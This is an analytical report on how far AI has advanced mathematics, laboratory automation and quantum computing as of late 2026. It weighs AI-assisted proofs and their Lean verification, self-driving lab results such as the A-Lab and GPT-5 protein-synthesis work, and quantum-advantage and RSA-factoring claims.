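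Alpöge and Buckmaster built on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) describes it as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower motion amplifies each ripple until that ripple dominates, and the mathematicians then add a finer one. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster used this approach to obtain a blow-up with a smooth force for Euler's equations, which describe fluids without friction.

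By November they no longer needed the force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that they wrote a readable proof for Euler's equations with Matei Coiculescu. Tao listed that autumn day's results by how well people had digested them, starting with Euler, then Navier–Stokes, then Riemann.

The Yang–Mills problem comes from the physics of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's proof settles half of it by showing that a pure version of the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, and it was still open as of late November. The five experts who accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also said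 that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

The 1991 local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the conjecture's proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

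### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives about 78,630, an error of roughly 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit applies at every larger size. People can check the limit at one million by counting primes, but only a proof can show that it holds at sizes too large to count.

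In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge shares the credit with Claude. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to apply them to the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested, for example, chaining together a certain construction about √X times when studying primes up to X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

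Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects to reports that AI solved the problem alone. He argues that current AI could not have done so without an exceptional mathematician to guide it. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on how the work began, but it can't show what AI would have done without Alpöge, because nobody tested this. The account also doesn't support calling Claude a mere assistant.

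The proof is correct, whoever deserves the credit. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it against four questions the day after the proof was released.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say the right thing? | It comes from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
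| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

This is much stronger than the usual evidence for a new theorem, which is that a few referees found no mistake. It is also strange, because nobody had read the whole proof.

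### Seventeen million lines or 76,000

The original proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Someone reading ten lines a minute, 40 hours a week, would need almost 14 years to finish it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines. The same reader would finish that version in about three weeks. Both versions prove the same theorems and passed independent checks.

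The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so most of its original length was unnecessary. But a shorter proof is not always clearer, and Sernau's team also released a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one.

Neither edition includes the explanation number theorists would normally expect of why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright, so anyone who wants the full argument still has to go to the Lean code. However, the draft came only two days after the announcement, so it is weak evidence of how long it will take to understand the proof.

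### Are theorems the product?

Rodriques doubted in December 2025 that AI-written proofs were worth much in themselves. Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, makes a fuller case for the same doubt. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

Bessis uses his own career as an example. He is best known for solving a classical problem about a family of symmetries, but he thinks the hard part was coming up with two definitions in an earlier paper, which he never submitted to a journal. Those definitions made that paper's main theorem easy to state and prove, and they later helped him solve the classical problem.

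Mathematicians reward theorems anyway, and Bessis thinks this used to work well. A hard theorem was almost always a sign that its author had found a new concept, and it was easier to judge than the concept itself. If AI can prove theorems without producing concepts that people can use, a theorem is no longer good evidence of a new concept. Universities might then go on counting theorems while nobody gets paid for understanding. Bessis also rejects Hinton's comparison of mathematics with chess, because the rules of chess are fixed, whereas mathematicians keep inventing new objects and deciding which questions are worth asking. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) took up the same comparison after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved".

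An AI proof could even do harm. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. A famous open problem gives people a reason to develop new methods, and an unreadable proof could remove that reason before the methods exist. Bessis did this on a small scale with a theorem of his own. He announced it on the last slide of a talk but never wrote down the proof, and he believes this removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

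One good reply is that understanding can come after the proof. People and AI are already working on it, as the readable Euler paper and the shorter Riemann proof show. Another is that the Riemann proof seems to contain new ideas, if Alpöge's description is accurate. AI can also keep a complete record of its failed attempts, while people usually throw theirs away. In the 2025 debate that Buzzard joined, Tao said that such records from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had been in some ways more interesting than its final results.

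The disagreement is partly about whether anyone will explain a proof once the prize for it has gone. If by the end of 2028 number theorists have used the method behind the Riemann proof to prove results that are not simple consequences of it, and can teach the method to graduate students, Bessis's worry will have been too strong in this case. If they still cite the Lean file as a black box, he will have been right.

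### Large theorems with small practical gains

Rodriques's doubt is partly about usefulness outside mathematics, and here he has a strong case. Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers. A test from 1976 can identify them with certainty if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge and Claude also proved the hypothesis in the form the test needs. But for a number with 1,024 binary digits, the test may have to try about a million smaller numbers. Programmers normally use a faster, random version, which after 40 trials has less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of accepting a number that isn't prime. Software will keep using the random version, even though the proof makes the slower test certain.

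The Navier–Stokes result has a similar limitation. Tao points out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do. A proof that blow-up is possible would interest them but would not radically change how they model the weather.

The Fourier transform looked more promising because it is already widely used. It breaks a signal into its frequencies, and devices use it to compress sound and images and to send data over radio. The standard algorithm for n data points takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* that on 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the standard mathematical model of such algorithms, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do better. This overturned the very old belief that n log n was optimal, and Lean has checked the proof.

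For a million data points, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If each step took the same time in both methods, the new one would be about 4.5 times faster. But the formulas leave out constant factors. If the new method's constant factor were ten times as large, it would be slower than the old one for a million points.

| Data points | Standard method | New method with ten times the overhead |
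|---|---|---|
| One million | 20 steps per point | 45 steps per point |
| One trillion | 40 | 63 |
| 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | 100 | 100 |

With a tenfold overhead, the new method would catch up only at 10³⁰ data points, far more than all the world's computers could store. The tenfold figure is invented, and a better version of the algorithm might have much less overhead. But even with no overhead, the gain at a million points could not exceed 4.5-fold, and a real device also spends time moving data in and out of memory.

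### Does checked reasoning carry over?

The best answer to Rodriques is that the theorems may matter less than the ability to produce reasoning that a computer can check. A program is also a precise object, so people can state what it should do and prove that it does. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, about using such proofs to decide whether to trust AI-written code.

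A new checker for Lean provides direct evidence that an AI-written proof can make a real program more trustworthy without slowing it down. After the bugs of August 2026, Claude wrote the checker, called con-leche, and a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, under Breitner's close supervision. de Moura reports that con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. People then used it to check the Riemann proof. Bugs could still remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code.

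Amazon's cloud business also uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access which data. According to the Lean website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then test whether the production code behaves like the model. The proofs themselves cover only the model. Amazon's use of Lean shows that a large company finds such proofs worth paying for, but it doesn't show that AI wrote them.

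Both examples had an exact specification. Most software doesn't, and writing one can involve the same difficulty as getting the three lines about Fermat right, on a much larger scale. If the specification for a payment system leaves out refunds, customers can lose money even after an AI proves that the system never loses any.

In science, a proof can show that a program solves an equation correctly, but only measurements can show that the equation describes a cell. Some people expect the training methods to carry over to science even if the proofs don't. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that whatever made AI this good at mathematics should also make it good at anything with a definite test, including AI research. Epoch asked AI models to invent a training technique, a task with a definite test, and they fell far short of the human researchers. But Epoch didn't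 test the unreleased model that solved Navier–Stokes, so the experiment is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument.

### Verdicts as of December 2026

In December 2025, forecasters and many mathematicians clearly underestimated what AI would be able to do in mathematics by December 2026. Expectations have since risen so quickly that they may no longer be too low. The "underhyped" verdict applies to proofs that Lean has checked against the right statement. An expert still needs to check a chatbot's proof in ordinary language, as the three retracted papers show.

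Vibe proving's usefulness to working mathematicians by the end of 2027 is also underhyped among people who share Rodriques's doubt. Mathematicians can now have AI check their own papers in Lean, which was impractical for most of them a year ago. This is valuable even if Bessis is right about theorems. Whether the famous proofs themselves will help mathematicians discover more is too uncertain to call.

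The famous proofs are overhyped among people who expect them to improve engineering, weather forecasts or encryption by 2030. Verified software is the most likely way for AI-written proofs to have a large effect outside mathematics by then. The measures to watch are the share of widely used security software that ships with machine-checked proofs, and how much of the proof writing AI does. If that share is still tiny in 2030, Rodriques will have been right about impact, though he gave his verdict before AI had proved any of these theorems.

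## Robots that run laboratory experiments

Unlike checking a proof, testing a new material or drug requires weighing powders, moving liquids and operating instruments. Many scientists already have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so robots that did this work faster would be useful even if AI produced no more ideas. Laboratories use three main types of automation.

| Type | What the machines do | Who chooses the next experiment |
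|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation, such as a liquid handler | Repeat a programmed task, for example filling 384 small wells | A scientist in the laboratory |
| Cloud laboratory | Carry out instructions that customers send over the internet | A scientist somewhere else |
| Self-driving laboratory | Run experiments and interpret the results | Software |

The types can overlap, because software can also send instructions to a cloud laboratory. King argues that automation becomes self-driving only when the results of one experiment determine the next without a person in between. He traces the design to Eve, a robot from 2015 that screened possible drugs and used each round of results to choose the next compounds.

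Fixed automation is the least ambitious type, and its value is the easiest to calculate. *Syndirella*, a paper on finding molecules that bind to proteins, estimates that robotic equipment for making compounds costs €36,600 and saves about €40 per compound compared with buying the compounds. The equipment therefore pays for itself after about 915 compounds. A laboratory that needs 1,000 compounds a year should probably buy it, but one that needs 50 would take about 18 years to recover the cost.

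### How the loop works

Suppose a chemist wants the recipe with the highest yield and can vary the temperature, the time and the amount of catalyst. A self-driving laboratory repeats these steps:

1. Software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested recipe, the model predicts a yield and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
2. The software picks the recipe with the largest expected gain over the best one found so far.
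3. Robots mix and heat the ingredients.
4. An instrument measures the yield.
5. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

The expected gain in step 2 differs from the predicted yield. Suppose the best recipe so far yields 60%. Recipe A will almost certainly yield 62%, while recipe B is equally likely to yield 46% or 70%. B's average is only 58%, but a bad result wastes only one experiment, because the chemist can always go back to the 60% recipe. B therefore has an expected gain of 5 points (half of 10), compared with 2 for A, so the software tries B. It will probably try similar recipes next if B yields 70%, and it avoids them if B yields 46%.

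### The acceleration factor

The usual measure of a self-driving laboratory's benefit is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference strategy needs / experiments the guided loop needs

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the guided loop needs to reach the same result. Suppose one recipe in 100 is good enough, and the reference strategy is to pick recipes at random. After 69 experiments, random picking has an even chance of having found a good one, because the chance that all 69 fail is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.5. If the guided loop typically needs 12 experiments, the acceleration factor is 69/12, or about six.

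In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a median of six in the published literature, with values ranging from 1.3 to 100. Only about 40% of the 111 studies they found on self-driving laboratories had directly measured performance.

Only seven of the 33 listed values come from laboratories that physically ran both strategies. For the other 26, researchers simulated the experiments using old results or a computer model. The seven physical comparisons have a higher median, 18, but three of them come from one research group. That group's results also varied greatly with the choice of target. Its software needed 18 times fewer experiments than a systematic grid search to match the best design on the grid, but 56 times fewer when the target was the best design the software had found.

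Most of the studies used random picking as the baseline, which is weak because few chemists choose experiments at random. In a simple search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten, a factor of only 1.3. The software did better on a harder problem with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

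Guided search should therefore help most when there are more variables than a person can track. It also helps most early on. Adesiji and colleagues found that its lead over random picking peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrank as random picking caught up.

### Why six times fewer experiments is not six times faster

A guided loop has to wait for each result before it chooses the next experiment, but random experiments can all run at once. A chemist could put all 69 random recipes on one 96-well plate and have the results the next day. If the guided loop tests one recipe a day, its 12 experiments use fewer ingredients but take 12 days. Testing recipes in batches avoids much of this delay, although the software then has less information when it chooses each recipe.

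The acceleration factor also leaves out all the work before and after the experiments. In this invented project, each experiment takes a day and the laboratory does one at a time:

| Days spent on | By hand | First guided project | Later guided project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the robots | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Experiments | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirming the result | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 30 |

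The acceleration factor is six, but the first project is only 1.3 times faster and later ones are 2.7 times faster. A laboratory that changes its research question every few months might have to repeat the set-up each time. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that leaving out set-up or human labour can raise a reported ratio even while confirmed findings per unit of resources fall.

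### The A-Lab and its 41 new materials

In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind reported that in 17 days a self-driving laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a lab that tried to make compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so other software could estimate which compounds were present. If the target compound made up less than half of the product, software used the failed attempts to choose a better recipe.

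Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly criticised the analysis soon after the paper came out. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to examine every product. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection was about disorder. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, the two metals alternate in a fixed pattern, while in a disordered one they occupy the same positions at random. Disorder is common in real materials but hard to calculate, so the database of predicted compounds listed only ordered versions. A material that chemists had known for decades in its disordered form could therefore appear there as a new, ordered one.

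Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 products that the team had classed as full successes, and more than one in many of them.

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The predicted X-ray pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team analysed a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
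| The compound itself is already known | 3 |

Five of the products were probably relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted extra data to show that the A-Lab had made the compounds, and agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do.

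Szymanski and colleagues conceded more in their *Author Correction* (2026), saying they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake (data leakage). They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

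The critics were therefore right about novelty. The two sides disagree about whether the A-Lab made its targets partly because they use different standards. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of the predicted order. By the looser standard, the A-Lab made 36 of 57 requested compounds, often mixed with by-products. That is a useful capability, but the A-Lab didn't discover dozens of materials. The closed loop also contributed less than the headline suggested, because 30 of the 36 compounds came from the initial recipes based on the literature.

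The robots collected real X-ray patterns, and the mistakes came from interpreting them. The software searched for evidence that the target compound was present. A careful chemist would also have asked whether a known compound, or a mixture of several, explained the pattern just as well. Automating the measurements but not this judgement shifts the bottleneck to the people who check the results. If a specialist needs two days per compound, the 41 claims from a 17-day run would take 82 days to check.

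Better software could eventually make these comparisons itself, but the problem continued after the A-Lab paper. In November 2025, Juelsholt said in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that prediction tools still often mistook known disordered materials for new ordered ones. One of his examples was a compound proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen model. When chemists made the compound, it turned out to be disordered.

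### GPT-5 and 29,527 protein mixtures

The best-documented recent system avoids the A-Lab's main weakness because its goal was to improve a single number that instruments can measure reliably. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this method, scientists break open bacteria, extract the machinery that makes proteins, and mix it with DNA and nutrients.

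In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a lab in which GPT-5 designed mixtures in batches, robots ran them, and GPT-5 analysed the results before designing the next batch. They report that the lab tested 29,527 different mixtures in six months. R&D World gives the number of experiments as 36,000. The cheapest mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram in materials, 40% less than the previous best of $698.

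Researchers set the earlier record with mixtures they chose using statistical software and their own expertise (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026, *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*).

| | Olsen and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixtures tested | 1,231 | 29,527 |
| Total materials cost per gram | $698 | $422 |
| Of which reagents | $60 | $26 |
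| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.0 g |

The 40% saving is real, but the comparison favours GPT-5. Olsen and colleagues were trying to reduce the cost of reagents and stopped once it was below $100 a gram. The bacterial extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the remaining cost, and GPT-5's task included reducing those costs too. Reagents account for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram, and most of the rest came from using less extract and DNA per gram of protein.

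The human-led project took about 175 hours of laboratory work and used only $8.35 worth of small-molecule reagents. GPT-5 tested 24 times as many mixtures, so its result depended heavily on the number of experiments the robots could run. Nobody can calculate an acceleration factor from the two projects, because they had different goals.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Halfway through, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract, while GPT-5 received internet access and an early version of the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Performance then jumped, but because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much of the jump was due to GPT-5.

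Before GPT-5 was given that paper, it had independently proposed several of the ingredients that made the earlier record possible. To show that GPT-5 was more useful than ordinary optimisation software or a team of biochemists, OpenAI and Ginkgo would have to give each of them the same robots and the same number of plates.

The $422 figure also excludes the cost of the six-month search. If the search had cost $1 million, users would have to make about 3.6 kilograms of protein to recover it. The figure is for one test protein, whereas Olsen and colleagues showed that their mixture could make more than 20 proteins and worked in three laboratories.

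### What robots still do badly

*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) notes that most robots in self-driving laboratories carry out movements without checking in real time whether they worked. If a procedure has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 60% of runs will finish without an error. If a camera and an AI model could catch and fix nine out of ten errors, that would rise to 95%. LIRA makes this kind of check with AI models that interpret images.

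Unusual materials cause other failures. The A-Lab could only work with substances that are stable in air. Some ingredients evaporated before they could react, and one product melted into a glass. Eleven of the 17 failed targets failed because the ingredients reacted too slowly. The standard remedy is to grind the powder again and reheat it, but the A-Lab's software had no option to do this. When the researchers did it by hand, they made two more of the targets.

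Troubleshooting often requires knowledge of both the chemistry and the machine. GPT-5 detected that identical mixtures on the same plate could differ by more than 40%, but it couldn't inspect the liquids. Ginkgo's staff tested them by hand, found ways to stop ingredients from forming solids, and diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a newer system that turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions and checks them for errors, but still needs an expert.

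A procedure that works in one laboratory may also fail in another. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.0 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the plates the robots used for screening, probably because the plates let in less oxygen. Rodriques said on Hard Fork that biologists often inherit procedures without fully understanding why they work. A person who learned a procedure from a colleague may follow rules that nobody wrote down, but a robot needs those rules as explicit instructions.

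Automation could worsen the shortage of such knowledge. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) worry that young researchers who never handle samples won't learn to recognise when an automated result is wrong. Laboratories could reduce this risk by having trainees repeat a few of the robots' experiments by hand.

### "Transformative" and "not there yet"

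Rodriques based his verdict of "appropriately hyped" on two claims that should be judged separately. The first, "not at all there yet", is about capability in December 2025, and the second, "totally transformative", is about usefulness and impact at a date he didn't give.

As of December 2026, "not there yet" is still right about robots that can take on an unfamiliar procedure without expert help. It is too pessimistic about narrow tasks that involve handling liquids and have a clear score, such as GPT-5's six-month project. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* describes another example, a robotic system that designed and tested enzymes until it had versions that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the original enzymes did.

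Robots are overhyped as "transformative" among investors who expect them to do most laboratory work by the end of 2030. Some are betting large sums on rapid progress. Periodic Labs, co-founded by one of the A-Lab paper's authors, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025 to build autonomous laboratories. AI models have become much better since GPT-5, but much of the human work in the GPT-5 project was physical, and a better model can't unload a plate or replace a cloudy solution.

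Rodriques's rating of "appropriately hyped" for 2040 is reasonable but very uncertain. Much of the lab work in biology is moving small amounts of liquid, error detection is improving, and laboratories can share the cost of setting up a procedure if it works on many identical machines.

A blind test would give better evidence. Organisers could pick 50 published procedures at random, repeat them by hand without releasing the results, and give a robotic laboratory two weeks to carry out each one without help from the original researchers. The verdict for 2030 would be too pessimistic if the robots matched at least 40 of the results by the end of 2028, and the estimate for 2040 would be too optimistic if they still matched fewer than ten in 2035.

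## Quantum computing

Developers of quantum computers seek money from many of the same investors and governments as AI developers, and make similar promises about new drugs and materials. They have been announcing breakthroughs for long enough that outsiders can check what became of them. Rodriques called quantum computing overhyped without giving a reason.

### Physical and logical qubits

A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is always one or the other. An exact description of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, but measuring them produces only one string of n bits, so a quantum computer can't try every answer at once and read out the best. It needs an algorithm that makes the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers have found such algorithms for only a few kinds of problem.

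Even good physical qubits make an error about once in 1,000 operations, and useful algorithms need billions of operations. Error correction therefore spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, the best-studied method, about half of the qubits in a square grid hold the information, and the rest repeatedly check them for errors. A common rule of thumb for the error rate of a logical qubit is

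logical error per round of checks ≈ 0.1 × (p / 1%)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate and d is the width of the grid, which contains 2d² − 1 physical qubits.

| Grid width | Physical qubits | Logical error if p = 0.1% | Logical error if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 11 | 241 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 640 |
| 27 | 1,457 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 164,000 |

If p is above 1%, a larger grid makes the logical qubit worse, because the extra qubits add errors faster than the checks can catch them.

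### Few tasks have a large advantage

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists problems for which a quantum computer should have a large advantage. It leaves out quadratic speed-ups, which reduce N steps to √N, because these are unlikely to make up for the overheads of early error-corrected machines. Many of the researchers work for companies that build or sell quantum computers, so they had little reason to make the list short.

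An invented example shows why a quadratic speed-up is often too small. Suppose a search takes N steps on an ordinary processor, at a billionth of a second each, and √N steps on an error-corrected quantum computer, at a hundredth of a second each. The quantum computer catches up only when √N reaches ten million, at which point both machines need about 28 hours. If 1,000 ordinary processors share the search in parallel, the quantum computer catches up only when the search takes about three years.

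Quantum computers have a much larger advantage in factoring large numbers and in some simulations of quantum systems. Kammerlander and colleagues put factoring among the problems with concrete cases where a quantum computer should outperform a classical one. They put finding a molecule's lowest energy, a central task in chemistry, in a less mature group, even though chemistry looks like a natural use because electrons in molecules obey quantum physics. Researchers still have to identify suitable hard cases for that group.

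There is also a theoretical reason why large advantages are rare. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a proof that a quantum computer can exponentially reduce how often it reads its input only if the problem has a structure it can exploit. Most business problems have no known structure of this kind.

### How claims of quantum advantage have fared

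A machine has a quantum advantage if it does something that no classical (ordinary) computer can do in a reasonable time. In 2019 Google claimed an advantage for Sycamore, a chip with 53 qubits. Sycamore applied random operations to its qubits and measured them, producing a million strings of bits in 200 seconds. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task.

That estimate assumed one particular classical algorithm. In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) used a better one and finished in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs). Sycamore was so noisy that it scored 0.002 on a scale where a perfect machine gets 1, so their simulation could skip most of the calculation and still do as well.

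In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 1,432 GPUs to produce three million strings in 86 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore. But their simulation was only about a tenth as accurate as the chip, and they raised their score by keeping the strings to which it assigned the highest probabilities. They also used about three times as much electricity as Sycamore.

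In 2023 IBM used 127 qubits to simulate a simple model of a magnet, and reported accurate results for cases that seemed out of reach for classical methods. Later classical methods reproduced the results with errors below 0.01, according to Turyshev (2026), in *Quantum Technologies*. One reason was the chip's layout. Each qubit had at most three neighbours, and the connections formed large loops, so the network looked locally like a branching tree. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, explain that one of the classical methods is exact on trees. Turyshev adds that the result does not make every 127-qubit calculation easy.

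### The claim of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a more careful experiment, described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026). Earlier experiments were hard to verify because nobody can directly check the output of a calculation that no classical computer can do. The new design started with Clifford operations, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently, so the researchers could measure how well the machine performed them. They then added 468 T gates, operations that make simulation hard. They placed these gates where they did not disturb the error checks, so they could still guarantee a minimum quality. In its announcement, IBM described the field as "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

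The circuit had 70 data qubits in a row and 70 layers of operations. Simulating it layer by layer could require 2⁷⁰ numbers, far more than any computer can store. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) instead simulated it along the row of qubits, which required only 2³⁵ numbers at a time (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*). They calculated the exact probability of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs. The quantum run had taken 16 minutes, but the classical calculation took far less than the years that would justify a claim of quantum advantage.

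The experimenters removed this shortcut in a new version, with 64 qubits and 314 T gates, by joining the ends of the row into a ring. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) responded to that version too, in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*.

| | Quantum computer | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
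| Guaranteed fidelity (1 is perfect) | 0.349 | 0.908 |

The weakness came from the verification method. The error checks left few places for T gates early in the circuit, so only one of the 314 was in the first 50 of 73 layers. Late T gates do little to make a circuit harder to simulate classically. Within a week, the experimenters posted another version with 35 T gates in its first half. Qiu and colleagues can't simulate it with their methods, but its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162.

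Other claims have been refuted only in part or not at all. In 2025 D-Wave claimed a quantum advantage in simulating magnetic materials. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025) showed that classical methods could handle some of the same cases. D-Wave replied in a 2025 comment on the paper that this narrowed its claim but did not overturn it.

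Google's 2025 Quantum Echoes experiment measured how a small disturbance spreads through 65 qubits. Google estimated that a supercomputer would take 13,000 times longer. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026), whose contact author works at Google, defends this claim against one family of classical methods. In *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (2026), Liu, Quek and colleagues found a fast classical method for qubits in a line. They say the problem remains open for two-dimensional grids, which is how Google's qubits were arranged.

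The baseline for a quantum computer is the best classical method, which keeps improving, partly because the AI industry pays for better GPUs. A claim that "a supercomputer would need 10,000 years" means only that the best method the developers tried would need that long. The claim should carry a date, and it is more credible if outsiders have spent a year or two looking for a faster classical method without finding one.

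Quantum machines probably have an advantage on some artificial tasks. In September, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimated that a supercomputer would need over a million years to match a 22-second run on 78 qubits. Even if that estimate holds up, the output is a list of random-looking strings that nobody needs.

### Breaking encryption

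RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The product of two secret prime numbers is public, but a classical computer would take far too long to find the primes. In RSA-2048, a common version, the product has 2,048 binary digits. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer find the primes.

Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that this would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney reduced the figure to less than a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). Three papers from 2026 go further: *The Pinnacle Architecture*, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* and *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. The last column below shows the number of qubits multiplied by the running time.

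| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with 0.1% errors | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Same | About 5 million |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | 139,000 | A week | Longer-range connections | 1 million |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 23,000 | 3.1 days | Qubits that almost never flip between 0 and 1 | 0.07 million |
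| Shared Lookups, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.7 days | As in 2025 | 2.7 million |

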